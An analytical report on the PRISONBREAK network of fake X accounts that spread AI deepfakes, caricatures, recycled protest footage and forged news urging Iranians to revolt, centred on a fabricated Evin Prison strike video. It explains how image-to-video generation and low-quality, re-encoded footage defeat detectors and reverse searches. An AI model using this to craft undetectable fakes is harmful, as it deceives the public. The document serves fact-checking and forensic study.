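# Deepfakes and invented personas in the PRISONBREAK influence operation against Iran

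## What PRISONBREAK was and how it was found

PRISONBREAK is the name researchers gave to a network of 53 X accounts that posed as ordinary Iranians and urged people in Iran to overthrow the Islamic Republic, partly with AI-made video, images and song. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates digital threats to human rights, and Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, exposed the network on 2 October 2025. Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) concluded in *We Say You Want a Revolution* that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it, though they could not confirm this.

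Such a campaign is usually called an influence operation, an organised effort to change what a population believes or does while hiding who is behind it. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly called on Iranians in June 2025 to stand up to their government, his message was much the same as the network's, but it was not an influence operation because everyone knew who was speaking. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to record a real event or person. An AI cartoon of a politician is not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for a recording. The network posted deepfakes, AI cartoons and existing footage with false captions, so "deepfake network" would describe only part of it.

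Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but roughly 99.5% of their posts came from January 2025 onward. Their activity during a war drew attention to them, and they were still posting when Citizen Lab published its findings.

### The war, the prison and the blackout

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, striking nuclear facilities, military sites and other infrastructure and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran responded with ballistic missiles and drones. On 22 June the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the next day Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June, which is why the conflict is called the Twelve-Day War, though some chronologies, including the one in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), run to 25 June. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding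 mission* (2026) cites figures of 1,082 to 1,190 deaths in Iran and 31 in Israel, but the mission could not verify the totals for either country.

Israel said it aimed to degrade Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Its bombing of oil facilities and the state broadcaster, along with Netanyahu's appeal, added to speculation that it also wanted the government to fall.

On 23 June Israeli aircraft struck Evin Prison, a 43-hectare compound in northern Tehran. Iran holds many of its political prisoners there, along with dual and foreign nationals whom it uses as leverage in negotiations. The prison has a long record of torture and solitary confinement. Human Rights Watch believes it held more than 1,500 people that day. The organisation used satellite images, heat data, videos and witness accounts to place the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m., during visiting hours. The strikes destroyed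 the main southern entrance and the visitors' building beside it, and badly damaged the clinic, the kitchen and several wards, including some that held dissidents.

A spokesperson for Iran's judiciary said on 9 July that 80 people had died. The government has not published all the names, and people who spoke to Human Rights Watch thought the real number was higher. According to the UN Human Rights Council, an organisation that documents civilian casualties independently confirmed 73 civilian deaths in the compound and estimated seven more that it could not confirm. About 80 is therefore a fair figure to use. The dead included prisoners, visiting relatives, guards doing their national service, and a social worker's five-year-old son.

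Israel's defence minister called the prison an "agency of government repression". A military spokesperson said Iran used it for intelligence operations against Israel, but offered no evidence. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the UN mission found any sign of a military target in the compound. Human Rights Watch called the attack an apparent war crime. Sara Hossain, the head of the UN mission, said in Geneva on 16 March 2026 that it was a war crime, as Farge (2026) reported for Reuters.

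Most Iranians had very little internet access during this period. The government began restricting access on 13 June, the first day of the war, and tightened its controls on 17 June. Around midday UTC on 18 June it cut almost all traffic with the outside world, citing the risk of cyberattacks. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), written with the monitoring project IODA and others, puts the fall in international traffic at about 90%. In a 2019 shutdown, the authorities had withdrawn the routes that foreign networks use to reach Iranian ones, which was visible from abroad. In 2025 they left the routes up and filtered the traffic at the border, so by some measures the country still looked connected.

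Service began to return unevenly on 21 June. The Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran* shows traffic at about a quarter of its normal level from that morning until 25 June. Two networks accounted for most of the early recovery, and the big mobile operators came back later. Anonymous, Niere and colleagues (2026) happened to be testing Iranian censorship from a rented server inside the country when the shutdown began. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* reports that they lost contact with the server on 18 June and regained it on 25 June.

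On 23 June, when the network called on the people of Tehran to go to Evin, many of them would have struggled to load X. Some could still do so, as Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, had 1.5 million users at the height of the shutdown, about a third of its usual number. The blackout probably also delayed genuine video from Tehran, which would have left early fakes with less competition, though nobody seems to have measured this.

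### From 37 accounts to 53

The trail began with a fake video of the Evin strike, which an account named @KarNiloufar posted while the bombing was still under way. Linvill's team at Clemson noticed a number of X accounts interacting with it, and picked out an initial set of 37 that had five things in common:

1. They posted during the same hours of the day.
2. They used X's web version on a computer, where most people use the phone app.
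3. They had stolen profile pictures that did not identify anyone, and nothing in their biographies that did either.
4. They put out the same content, down to identical strings of hashtags.
5. They all dated from 2023, and almost all stayed silent until January 2025.

None of these proves much alone. Real Iranians who criticise their government have good reason to hide their faces; the UN mission documented the arrest and prosecution of social media users for such criticism during and after this war. Activists also deliberately copy each other's hashtags. It is harder to explain innocently why dozens of accounts were created in the same year, posted almost nothing until the same month, and then posted the same things at the same hours from desktop computers.

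However, once a team has selected accounts for certain shared traits, finding those traits across the network is no longer fresh evidence that the accounts belong together. Several of the signs that Citizen Lab later cites, such as the working hours, the web client and the long silence, are on Linvill's original list. Evidence from outside the list is stronger, especially the unusual email domain behind about half of the accounts. It would also help to know how many ordinary Persian-language accounts would pass the same five-part filter, but Fittarelli and colleagues do not give that figure. The case for coordination is still strong, but it rests on fewer independent pieces of evidence than a quick reading might suggest.

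Linvill passed the 37 accounts to Citizen Lab, which extended the set to the 53 in its published list. Citizen Lab compared hashtags, shared links and posting times across accounts, and used network-analysis software to map the relationships between them. Fittarelli and colleagues call these accounts "confirmed" but do not state the criteria an account had to meet.

The list of accounts and the text disagree in two places. According to the text, every confirmed account opened between February and December 2023, but the list gives February 2025 as the joining date of @NPiruzi. This could be a typing error, since two other accounts on the list joined in February 2023. If the date is right, the operators were still adding accounts after the network became active. The list also omits @nnikafaz43, which the text describes as a PRISONBREAK account that passed off someone else's protest video as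 its own. Whether the true count is 53 or 54 makes no real difference, but anyone reusing the list as data should know about both discrepancies.

### What data the researchers had

The researchers did most of the close reading manually. They saved posts with their pictures and videos, listed the links the accounts shared, and recorded each profile's public details: creation date, biography, followers, pictures, and the partly masked email address that X reveals. For counts across the whole network, they used the Clemson hub's access to X data through an authorised third-party platform.

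Outsiders can establish when an account posted, what kind of software it used, and which other accounts repeated its posts. But X does not disclose the identifying information it holds, and Fittarelli and colleagues say this is why they could not determine who ran the network. Citizen Lab sent X its list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no answer by the time it published.

### How they judged what was AI-made

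No single test can identify AI-made video, so the researchers combined several weak ones. They looked for mistakes that generators tend to make in hair, fingers and eye movement, and for backgrounds with distorted figures or crowds that move unnaturally. In a clip from 15 June that purports to show Iranians queuing at cash machines, one of the bodies blurs and loses its shape. Such an error is decent evidence that a video is AI-made, but heavy compression can also smear a real person, and a clip without visible errors may come from a better generator.

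In a clip from 20 June that supposedly records people shouting slogans from their homes, the picture repeats several times while the sound continues without a break, so someone must have laid the sound over a separate video. The mismatch is good evidence of tampering, but anyone can make such an edit with ordinary software, so it is not evidence of AI, and such clips should not be counted as deepfakes.

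The researchers also used online detectors and name two, Hive and Image Whisperer. An AI detector typically estimates how likely it is that a picture or video came from a generator. These tools sometimes miss generated files and flag real ones, and they tend to do worse on files that a social media platform has shrunk and re-encoded, as every file in this case had been. The bigger problem is that Fittarelli and colleagues report no scores and do not identify the clips they ran through either tool. The detectors may well have informed their judgement, but readers cannot check how.

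As a result, some of the verdicts are inconsistent. On 13 June, the first day of the war, the network shared at least nine posts with videos of supposed unrest and burning military vehicles. Fittarelli and colleagues write in the main text that they cannot verify any of these videos and that some may be AI-generated, but in a caption some thirty pages later they describe the videos as "likely AI-generated". Nothing in the intervening pages justifies the stronger wording, so the weaker wording is more reliable. The verdict that the Evin video is fake has better support, since BBC Persian also judged it a fabrication.

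### Publication and retelling

Citizen Lab's report on PRISONBREAK appears online with two dates. The PDF, Report No. 189, is dated 2 October 2025, while the web page where Fittarelli and colleagues present the same findings is dated 14 October. The earlier date is correct. Readers were already discussing the findings on 7 October in the comments under the security writer Bruce Schneier's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025), and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1221* also gives 2 October. Citizen Lab probably reposted the page later, because the database links to an older address for it and the current version corrects small errors in the PDF's captions.

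Secondhand accounts contain some important errors. CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*, a news story from the week of release, misdates the war to 2023 and the Evin strike to 24 June. The AI Incident Database reports the finding of Israeli involvement as one of "medium confidence", but Fittarelli and colleagues used that phrase for the link between the network and a separate pro-Israel account, @TelAviv_Tehran. They rated Israeli government involvement as the high-likelihood scenario.

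The findings circulated again in April 2026. By then, a second Israeli and US air campaign, which began on 28 February, had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and readers could easily have mistaken material about June 2025 for news of the current war. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*, which embeds X posts from 21 April 2026, gives the correct publication date but wrongly puts the fake Evin video at 11:52 a.m. The network first mentioned the explosions at that time and posted the video at 12:05. The "fake Iranian victims" in the headline come from a different project, and Citizen Lab reported no such victims in PRISONBREAK.

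## The fake video of the Evin Prison strike

The video that led Linvill's team to the network lasts six seconds. It is grainy and black and white, like footage from a security camera pointed at the main gate of Evin Prison. A label in the top left corner reads "CAMERA 07". Just before the two-second mark the gate explodes, and then the straight lines of a door wobble. These details come from *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025), a check by the verification team at Australia's ABC News.

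Israel did bomb that gate on 23 June 2025, so the clip is a fake recording of a real event. Exposing this kind of fake is awkward because people who learn that the video is false may conclude that the strike was too. ABC News made clear that it did not doubt the strike, and pointed to other videos of smoke around the prison that it could match to real locations.

The evidence that someone fabricated the clip is very strong. It is less certain that the clip is strictly a deepfake, because the evidence of AI use is good but weaker.

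### From one photograph to six seconds

An image-to-video generator is an AI tool that turns a still picture into a short video. The user supplies the picture, usually with a line of text describing what should happen next. *LTX-Video* (2025), a technical paper on one such model, notes that the starting picture can be a real photograph or an AI-made one.

The software compresses the photograph into a compact numerical code and sets this as the first frame. The later frames begin as random noise. The model removes the noise in small steps, guided by the text and the photograph, until it has a sequence that plausibly follows from the first frame. It then converts the codes back into pictures. *FramePrompt* (2025) treats the task as a kind of completion, in which the model keeps the frame it has and fills in the rest. A six-second clip at 24 frames a second has 144 frames, so the model would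 generate 143 of them.

The model in the *Step-Video-TI2V Technical Report* (2025) gives the user more control, with a setting for how much movement the clip should contain. All three papers date from the first half of 2025, so the technique was public by the time of the strike, though nothing connects these models to the Evin clip.

To make the clip this way, a person would have needed a photograph of the gate, a prompt for an explosion, and probably several attempts. They could then have used ordinary editing software to remove the colour, add grain and put a camera label in the corner.

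Investigators often check war footage by geolocation, which means matching a video's buildings and landmarks to a known place. An animated photograph of the real gate will pass this check. ABC News found that the clip resembled the entrance on Google Street View and said this made verification harder.

### Why a bad picture makes a good fake

People expect security footage to be blurry and colourless, so these faults don't make them suspicious. The blur also hides small errors that might otherwise reveal a fake. An explosion makes a fake harder to detect too, since smoke and flying debris have no fixed shape that a viewer could compare with the real thing.

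However, poor quality is not evidence that a video is fake, because plenty of genuine video is also poor. Matthew Stamm, who runs a media forensics laboratory at Drexel University, makes this point in *The number one sign you're watching an AI video*, a BBC Future article reprinted by BusinessGhana. He argues that blurry AI videos are the most likely to trick people, at least for now.

The clip's appearance also made its source harder to find. A reverse image search, which looks online for pictures similar to a given one, might have led journalists from the clip to the old photograph. But *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025), a fact check by the German broadcaster DW, points out that low quality and missing colour both make such searches harder.

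AI detectors do worse on such material because they often rely on faint traces that generators leave in an image's fine detail. Shrinking, recompressing and discarding colour information can smear or erase these traces, according to *INSIGHT* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-made images.

More recent detectors have not solved the problem. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a test that simulated online sharing of AI-made crisis videos. The researchers re-encoded the videos, halved the resolution, cut the frame rate to eight frames a second and added a fake news badge. Conventional detectors were already weak on the unaltered clips. Detectors built on large AI models that can interpret video became more likely to label the clips "real" as the changes accumulated.

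According to *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), the ordinary flaws of real cameras, such as sensor noise and autofocus that keeps readjusting, can also cause some detectors to flag real footage as fake. For one forensic tool, the rate of false alarms rose by about 20 percentage points. A detector's result on a clip like the Evin one would therefore be weak evidence, whether it labeled the clip real or fake.

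Experts disagreed about whether another video from the same war was authentic, and the disagreement remained unresolved. On 15 June, Iranian state media circulated a clip, filmed off a security monitor, of a strike on Borhan Street in the Tajrish neighbourhood of Tehran. The strike and its civilian victims were real. According to *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025), some tools available to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a panel that the human rights organisation WITNESS runs to examine suspected fakes, found signs of generative AI in the clip. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no conclusive signs of fakery.

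The Evin clip could easily have ended in the same stalemate. It did not, mainly because investigators found the photograph.

### The photograph and the other clues

The photograph appeared in a Persian-language Voice of America article in May 2023, and DW thinks it came from an X post that January. It shows a wider view of the entrance than the clip does. The forensic team at GetReal, a company Farid co-founded to combat deepfakes, found that a 2023 image of the prison matches the clip's first frame, which is where an image-to-video generator would place its source image.

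The clip and the photograph show the same tiles missing on the left side of the entrance. This proves little by itself, because the prison might well have left them unrepaired for two years. The shrubs in the lower right corner are much stronger evidence that the clip is fake. They are bare in both, but should have been in leaf in June. DW found summer pictures of the prison with dense foliage, and Iranian news agencies' photographs from after the strike also show leaves on the trees and bushes. A real security camera would also have needed almost exactly the same view of the gate as the photographer had years earlier.

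This effectively rules out the clip as a recording of 23 June. A human editor could still have made it, because pasting a stock explosion over the same photograph would produce the same match and the same bare shrubs.

The evidence that AI was used to make the video comes from how things move in it. Generators often have difficulty keeping rigid objects rigid, because they predict how a scene should look without a fixed model of each object's shape. The wobbling door fits this well, and an editor working by hand would have had little reason to bend it. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* adds that experts saw inconsistencies in the explosion. But heavy compression can also distort edges, so the wobble doesn't prove that AI was used.

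The remaining clues are weaker. ABC News points to the English label in a country where most people speak Persian. However, manufacturers sell security equipment with English menus worldwide, and anyone can add a label to a video. CBS News also lists an incorrect sign above the door but does not explain what is wrong with it. Garbled lettering would suggest AI, while an outdated sign would also point to the old photograph.

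### What the experts concluded

Farid was more cautious than some of the headlines. He told ABC News that the video was too poor for proper analysis "using forensics or our models", and that his team had doubts about its authenticity. He said it "seems more likely" that someone had used an image-to-video generator with the 2023 photograph as the source. CBS News reported him saying only that such a tool may have made the clip. His judgement evidently rested on the photograph, since his company's detection models could not determine whether the video was fake.

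ABC News, CBS News and DW all relied partly on Farid, so their verdicts are not fully independent of one another. *Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare*, a *New York Times* article of 15 July 2025 by Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, credits Farid's company with flagging the video first. DW also compared the pictures itself, and it cites fact-checkers who had already judged the clip inauthentic, including the French newspaper Libération and the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Fittarelli and colleagues note that BBC Persian called the video "fabricated".

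Amnesty International's *Deliberate Israeli attack on Tehran's Evin prison must be investigated as a war crime* (2025) also analyzes the footage and concludes that someone digitally manipulated it, probably using an old photograph of the gate. It does not mention AI, which seems reasonable if the photograph is the main evidence.

WITNESS reached a similar conclusion but gives a different date for the source images. Alimardani and Gregory, who both work there, call the clip a likely AI creation and say that the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force corroborated the findings. They write that the clip contained still images of the gate from an article published in 2021, two years before the date that DW and GetReal give, but they do not identify the article. News sites often reuse archive pictures, so the same photograph may have appeared in both years. The investigators may also have had different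 pictures in mind, or one of the dates may be wrong. The discrepancy does not make the clip more credible, because a photograph from either year is too old to show the strike.

No one has published the original file of the Evin clip or identified the software used to make it. Some fake videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv still carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, but none of those who checked the Evin clip reported a watermark. The clip's maker is also unknown. Amnesty traced it to Persian-language Telegram channels but could not trace it further. Fittarelli and colleagues call the clip AI-generated without qualification, but the published evidence better supports calling it fabricated, probably with AI.

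### How the clip reached the news

At 1:21 p.m. Tehran time on the day of the strike, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, confirmed on X that Israeli forces had hit Evin. Minutes later the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted the clip. Sa'ar wrote that Iran had ignored warnings to stop targeting civilians and that Israel's response was "Viva la libertad, carajo!" (Spanish for "Long live freedom, damn it!").

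News organisations then had a confirmed attack, a recognisable location and a video from a senior minister of the attacking country. *The New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD featured or referred to the clip, according to DW. Alimardani and Gregory also name Sky News. The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran's notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* presented the clip as "the moment" of the strike.

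Sa'ar's post did not establish where the footage came from, although an official source is normally a reason to trust that a video is at least connected with the event. A minister can share a fake video believing it is real. When CBS News published its story that week, neither Israeli nor Iranian officials had commented on whether the video was authentic.

Several news outlets withdrew the video within days. Farid raised his doubts on LinkedIn on 24 June, the day after the strike. By the time ABC News published its check on 25 June, *The New York Times* had removed its references to the clip and added a note that the footage "appears to have been digitally manipulated". DW reported on 27 June that the *Times*, the BBC and ARD had deleted the footage and added disclaimers. Myers and his colleagues later acknowledged in the *Times* that the paper had at first reported the video as real.

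Not every outlet corrected its coverage. A copy of The Independent's page saved in January 2026 still describes the clip as the moment of the strike. The BBC had also used the video before its Persian service exposed it as fake. The PRISONBREAK network then put the same video into a forged BBC Persian bulletin.

Fake security footage kept appearing after the war. On 1 December 2025 an Instagram account posted a compilation of supposedly leaked recordings of Israeli missiles hitting Iranian bases. Schenk (2025), in *AI Videos Of Iranian Bases Hit By Israeli Missiles Are NOT Real*, found glitches typical of AI in several of the clips, but traced one to an Iranian television station. The fakes in this compilation had more details to check than the gate and shrubs in the Evin video. In one, experts consulted by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact noticed impossibly wide keyboards and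 a man sitting motionless during an explosion.

### What the clip leaves out

A strike did hit the main gate, as the clip shows. William Goodhind, an imagery analyst quoted in The Washington Post's *Israeli strike hit four areas in notorious Tehran prison*, thought the attack was meant to hit access points, such as the northern and southern gates, and to kill prison staff in the central buildings.

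The real gate looked very different after the strikes. Human Rights Watch verified a video that shows the eastern side of the entrance almost completely destroyed. The video was posted at 3:01 p.m., about three hours after the fake appeared on X. Later footage shows a large crater at the visitors' building beside the entrance, where families had handed in clothes and medicine for prisoners. A witness who was outside immediately after the strikes saw several people injured and possibly dead. Amnesty verified footage of rescuers carrying someone away from the rubble on a stretcher.

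The gate was only a small part of the attack. The Washington Post found damage to at least 17 buildings in four areas. BBC News, in *'I thought it was the end of my life'*, reported at least 28 damaged buildings and at least six projectiles. Forensic Architecture (2025), a research group that investigates state violence, also counted six strikes. Human Rights Watch marked eight apparent impact sites but could not be sure that each was a direct hit, partly because the early satellite images had low resolution and crews had started clearing debris by 25 June. Some of the places hit were more than 500 metres apart, according to Amnesty.

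Many of the roughly 80 deaths happened well away from the main gate. Iranian state media reported that at least nine women, one man and a child died in the administrative building. A man told The Washington Post that at the northern visitors' gate he carried five people who appeared to be dead. He also saw a father try to revive his daughter for about two hours before she died. The father and daughter had come with a document for a relative's release.

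Alimardani and Gregory contrast these deaths with the clean, precise strike in the clip. An Israeli military spokesman had also claimed precision, saying the operation was designed to limit harm to imprisoned civilians. The choice of weapons gives the claim some support, since Goodhind thought they were less powerful than those used to level a building. But the strike came during visiting hours, when the buildings were full of civilians, so accuracy did little to protect them.

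A viewer who saw only the fake video would have known that Israel hit the gate, but nothing about the people inside the prison. Removing the clip corrects the false impression but does not show what happened to those people. Journalists and human rights groups had to document that separately, using satellite images, genuine videos and interviews, and much of their work came out weeks later. It is unknown how much the clip affected what people believed about the deaths.

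The video also gave a misleading impression of what the strike meant for the prisoners. A prison gate blowing open looks like a liberation with Sa'ar's slogan above it. One former prisoner told The Washington Post that he had dreamed of seeing those gates come down. When he ran towards the explosions on 23 June, he found rubble and "complete chaos".

Motahareh Goonei, a political activist in solitary confinement, told BBC News that she pounded on her cell door and could not get out until another prisoner freed her. Guards then tried to stop inmates from leaving. The man at the northern gate said he saw guards shoot at the feet of prisoners trying to escape. Iranian authorities say 75 inmates fled and some later returned or were caught. Many others went to worse prisons. A relative of one man transferred to the Greater Tehran Penitentiary said the authorities had locked more than 120 people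 in a hall meant for 30 or 40.

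## Other AI-made content, recycled footage and forged news reports

The Evin clip got the most attention of the network's fakes, but PRISONBREAK accounts also posted AI-generated scenes of unrest and theft, cartoons of Iran's supreme leader, a protest song performed by AI copies of three real singers, other people's protest footage, and forged news reports. Some of this material took little more than a cropping tool to make.

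These kinds of content also deceive in different ways. AI-made material shows something that no camera recorded. An edited video changes the picture or replaces the sound in existing recordings. Recycled footage can be entirely genuine but have a caption that gives the wrong author, place or date. A forged news report carries the name of a publisher that never published it. One item can be two of these, as when a forged BBC bulletin contained the Evin clip. But each kind needs a different check. Looking for deformed hands won't expose a real video with a false caption, while asking the BBC can expose a forged bulletin even if no one knows how it was made.

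### AI scenes meant to look real

On 15 June, two days after the war began, the network posted videos of Iranians queuing at banks and starting to riot. CyberScoop reported that one came with messages such as "The Islamic Republic has failed!" Other posts told followers to withdraw their own money. Fake bank queues are potentially more harmful than most fakes, because people who believe that others are emptying the banks have good reason to join them. The videos could have helped start a real bank run, though there is no evidence that they did.

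The only published evidence of AI in the bank-queue video is one misshapen body. Fittarelli and colleagues take it as a sign that the footage was AI-generated, while CyberScoop says that someone had probably used AI to alter the video, which would mean it began as a recording of a real queue. Either process could have produced the misshapen body. Investigators found a source photograph for the Evin clip, but nobody has published one for this video. Fittarelli's team says that at least one other bank-queue post also has signs of AI, but doesn't describe them.

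A video that @Nedakkkhal posted on 3 August appears to show officials carrying off resources. As a gate opens in the top right corner, the wall beside it moves too. The movement resembles the wobbling door in the Evin clip and probably has the same cause. Compression is a less likely explanation, because it would not normally make a wall move in step with something next to it. Fittarelli and colleagues say only that the video "appears to be" AI-generated, and the moving wall, the only clue they give, does not support a much stronger claim. They do not link the scene to a named official or place, so fact-checkers have little else to test.

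Some of what the network posted about shortages was not invented. Around the same time, another account shared a video quoting Banafsheh Zahraei, a water resources expert, who warned that one of Tehran's main dams would run out of water by the end of September. Fittarelli's team does not call that video fake, and Iranian officials had also warned in July that the capital's water could run out within weeks. Viewers who knew the shortage was real may have found the video of thieving officials easier to believe.

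In mid-August @KarNiloufar posted a video, supposedly "from the streets of Spain", of a digital billboard denouncing Iran's water crisis. The building is real, a well-known cinema in central Madrid called the Cine Callao, but Fittarelli and colleagues found that someone had laid AI-generated frames over its exterior. The video therefore combines AI-made images with ordinary editing. Like the Evin clip, it would pass a location check, but it should be easier to disprove because the cinema's staff and thousands of passers-by would know what had been on the building. Its likely appeal to Iranians was the suggestion that people abroad had noticed their problems.

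The pictures of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, in an ambulance are harder to assess. @azad_leylaas posted them on 25 June, the day after the ceasefire, and at least nine of the network's accounts reposted, quoted or replied to posts containing them. Fittarelli and colleagues call the pictures AI-generated but do not point to any flaw in them. Still images offer an investigator fewer clues than video because they cannot show unnatural movement. It is unclear whether the network wanted people to believe the pictures or laugh at them. Khamenei was in his eighties, so an ambulance trip was plausible, and at least some viewers could have taken the pictures for news.

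### Open caricature

Other AI videos were not meant to look real. In one from late July, Khamenei steals water from a baby. In another, from 11 August, a bomb made of water bottles and a timer goes off, and a caption reads "Water is our inalienable right, thirst is the end of our life." A third, from June, re-enacts a scene from *Downfall*, the 2004 German film about Hitler's last days, with Khamenei as Hitler and men who appear to be from Iran's Revolutionary Guards as the Nazi officials.

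The *Downfall* video, like the other two, is an AI caricature and does not belong in a count of deepfakes. People have parodied the scene for years, and even a viewer who had never seen the film would be unlikely to think Khamenei had really been filmed in Hitler's bunker. It is still the closest of the three to a deepfake, because it puts Khamenei into what looks like film footage, and its maker may well have used the same software as someone making a serious fake.

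They still mislead people about who is speaking. Anyone who saw the baby video on @feridounazari's account would have taken it for the opinion of an angry Iranian, but the account belonged to an influence operation.

Governments and their supporters have since used very similar material openly. Euronews (2026) describes an AI-made music video, shared by the Iranian embassy in South Africa, in which Donald Trump sings about the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian group called Explosive Media also mocks Trump in Lego-style animations. The embassy's video is propaganda and no more realistic than the PRISONBREAK cartoons, but viewers could see which government had shared it.

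Viewers already knew the baby video was AI-generated, so a platform's AI label would have added no information. They needed to know that the account was fake, which they could not have learned by examining the video more closely.

### Three singers and a changed song

The network's most elaborate known fake was a music video that used the faces of three famous Iranians. All three live in Iran and have been imprisoned for supporting the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022 and 2023. The protests began after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old arrested for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly, died in police custody.

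Shervin Hajipour wrote "Baraye", the song that became the movement's anthem. Mehdi Yarrahi, a pop singer and composer, recorded songs for the protests and later one supporting women who remove their headscarves. The authorities severely tortured the rapper Toomaj Salehi and sentenced him to death in April 2024, but the sentence was later overturned.

"Baraye" means "for" or "because of". In September 2022 Iranians were using Twitter to post their reasons for protesting, starting each one with that word. Hajipour set the posts to music. The lyrics list reasons ranging from dancing in the street to polluted air, stray dogs and Afghan refugee children, and end with the movement's slogan. The authorities arrested Hajipour the day after the song's release. The song drew about 40 million views on Instagram in less than 48 hours and won a Grammy the following February.

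The original song lists reasons and leaves listeners to decide what should follow from them, but the fake version calls for revolution. Fittarelli and colleagues translate its main chorus roughly as "revolution for life, revolution for hope, revolution for freedom", and the verses mention the water crisis of summer 2025 and other grievances. The chorus keeps "life" and "freedom" from the slogan but drops "woman". Hajipour had taken the original lyrics from real Iranians' posts on Twitter, and three years later fake accounts posing as Iranians spread the rewritten version on the same site.

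Someone uploaded the video on 13 August 2025 to a YouTube channel called "The War of Life". The channel had opened that day, and its only other video was a short extract from the same one. PRISONBREAK accounts were sharing the full video on X by the next day.

The errors are much better evidence than one blurred body in a queue:

- In one shot Salehi has a duplicate of his neck tattoo, and in another he has no neck tattoo at all.
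- A man who seems to be a second Hajipour walks backwards.
- Crowds slide along as a single block.

The tattoo is the most useful clue because it can be compared with real photographs of Salehi. Compression might blur a tattoo until it disappears, but it won't add a second one. A generator could make this mistake if it produced the shots separately and kept no record of what was on his neck. The sliding crowds are also consistent with AI generation, because generators can render distant people as a moving pattern.

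These clues are all visual. The pictures are clearly deepfakes, and the three men clearly did not perform the audio, but the evidence that AI made the audio is weaker. Fittarelli's team says that the network used AI to change the lyrics but does not explain how the voices were made. They could have come from software that imitates a voice from recordings, a human impressionist, or a few singers whom most listeners could not tell apart from the originals.

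Unlike the Evin clip, which attributed no words to anyone, this video shows three identifiable singers calling for revolution in a country that has already jailed them for their politics. An official who believed it, or found it convenient to believe it, could have used it against the singers, who bore this risk instead of the video's makers. There is no report that any official did so, and the tattoos would have helped Salehi show that the video was fake.

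AI music does not have to borrow anyone's identity like this. The National's *Iranians embrace AI singer Nava's revolutionary anthem* (2026) describes a singer named Nava, whom the London-based British-Iranian artist Farbod Mehr created with AI. Mehr told the audience that Nava's face was based on portraits of women from Iran's Qajar era, women in Iranian art and the artist's own female Instagram followers. Nava's song, based on an Iranian revolutionary poem, has had more than 13 million views on Instagram. This suggests that an Iranian protest song can find a large audience with an openly artificial singer. But whoever made the fake "Baraye" probably wanted the credibility of three men who, unlike Nava, had prison records.

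### Other people's footage and borrowed sound

From 20 June the network urged Iranians to go out on their balconies at eight each evening and shout "Death to Khamenei", and it posted videos of people supposedly doing so. Most were dark, poor-quality clips that showed nobody shouting, so nearly all the evidence of a protest was in the sound. Such clips are very easy to fake, and the methods that Fittarelli and colleagues found did not require AI.

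The simplest was to repost another person's video. Three accounts implied that they had filmed chanting in their own neighbourhoods, but each clip had already appeared elsewhere:

| PRISONBREAK account | Posted | Earlier copy | How the clips match |
|---|---|---|---|
| @amirhosstav | 21 June | 15 June, unrelated account | Same roof, light, foliage and antenna, despite cropping and stronger colours |
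| @Eldenminareza | 23 June | 18 June, unrelated account | Same video |
| @nnikafaz43 | 23 June | 17 June, VOA Farsi | Same sound, length and content, despite cropping |

VOA Farsi is the Persian service of the US broadcaster Voice of America. Fittarelli's team thinks the old video may have been cropped to make it harder to find. Cropping could also have removed a logo or made the clip fit a phone screen.

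The dates prove that @amirhosstav and the others did not film new protests on the evenings in question. Fittarelli's team could not verify the original videos, but they may well show real protesters shouting those words somewhere in Iran a few days earlier. The accounts lied about who filmed the videos and when, which made a handful of recordings look like chanting that was still going on, and in more places.

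Two other clips had borrowed sound. In the 20 June clip whose picture loops while the chanting continues, the sound appears to be a shortened, processed copy of the audio from the same VOA Farsi video. The picture is grainy and seems to have been filmed off another screen. The network therefore seems to have used one VOA recording twice, first with different footage and then, three days later, almost in full.

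The second clip, also from 20 June, is clumsier. The chanting stops at nine seconds while the video continues. Someone speaks at ten seconds, a short silence follows, and the chanting resumes at twelve. Fittarelli and colleagues think the voice belongs to the person making the clip. Crowds do stop for breath, so a pause alone would prove little. The silence is more suspicious because a phone on a balcony in Tehran should have kept picking up some background noise, but this is still weaker evidence than the loop.

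Fittarelli's team is too confident about the origin of the rest of the balcony videos. They counted at least nine from 20 to 22 June and concluded that the operators had probably made them, because they could find no earlier copies. But the clip that @amirhosstav posted on 21 June fits the same description, and an earlier copy of it existed. Failing to find a source is poor evidence that none exists, especially for dark, possibly cropped videos. The nine may include both the operators' own work and recycled clips that nobody has traced.

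Recycled footage has continued to mislead people in later conflicts. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, says in its 2026 analysis *Iran's Information War* that such footage gets past people's first doubts because it is real. For example, a video of an Indian Tejas fighter crashing at the Dubai air show in November 2025 circulated as footage of an American F-16 shot down over the United Arab Emirates.

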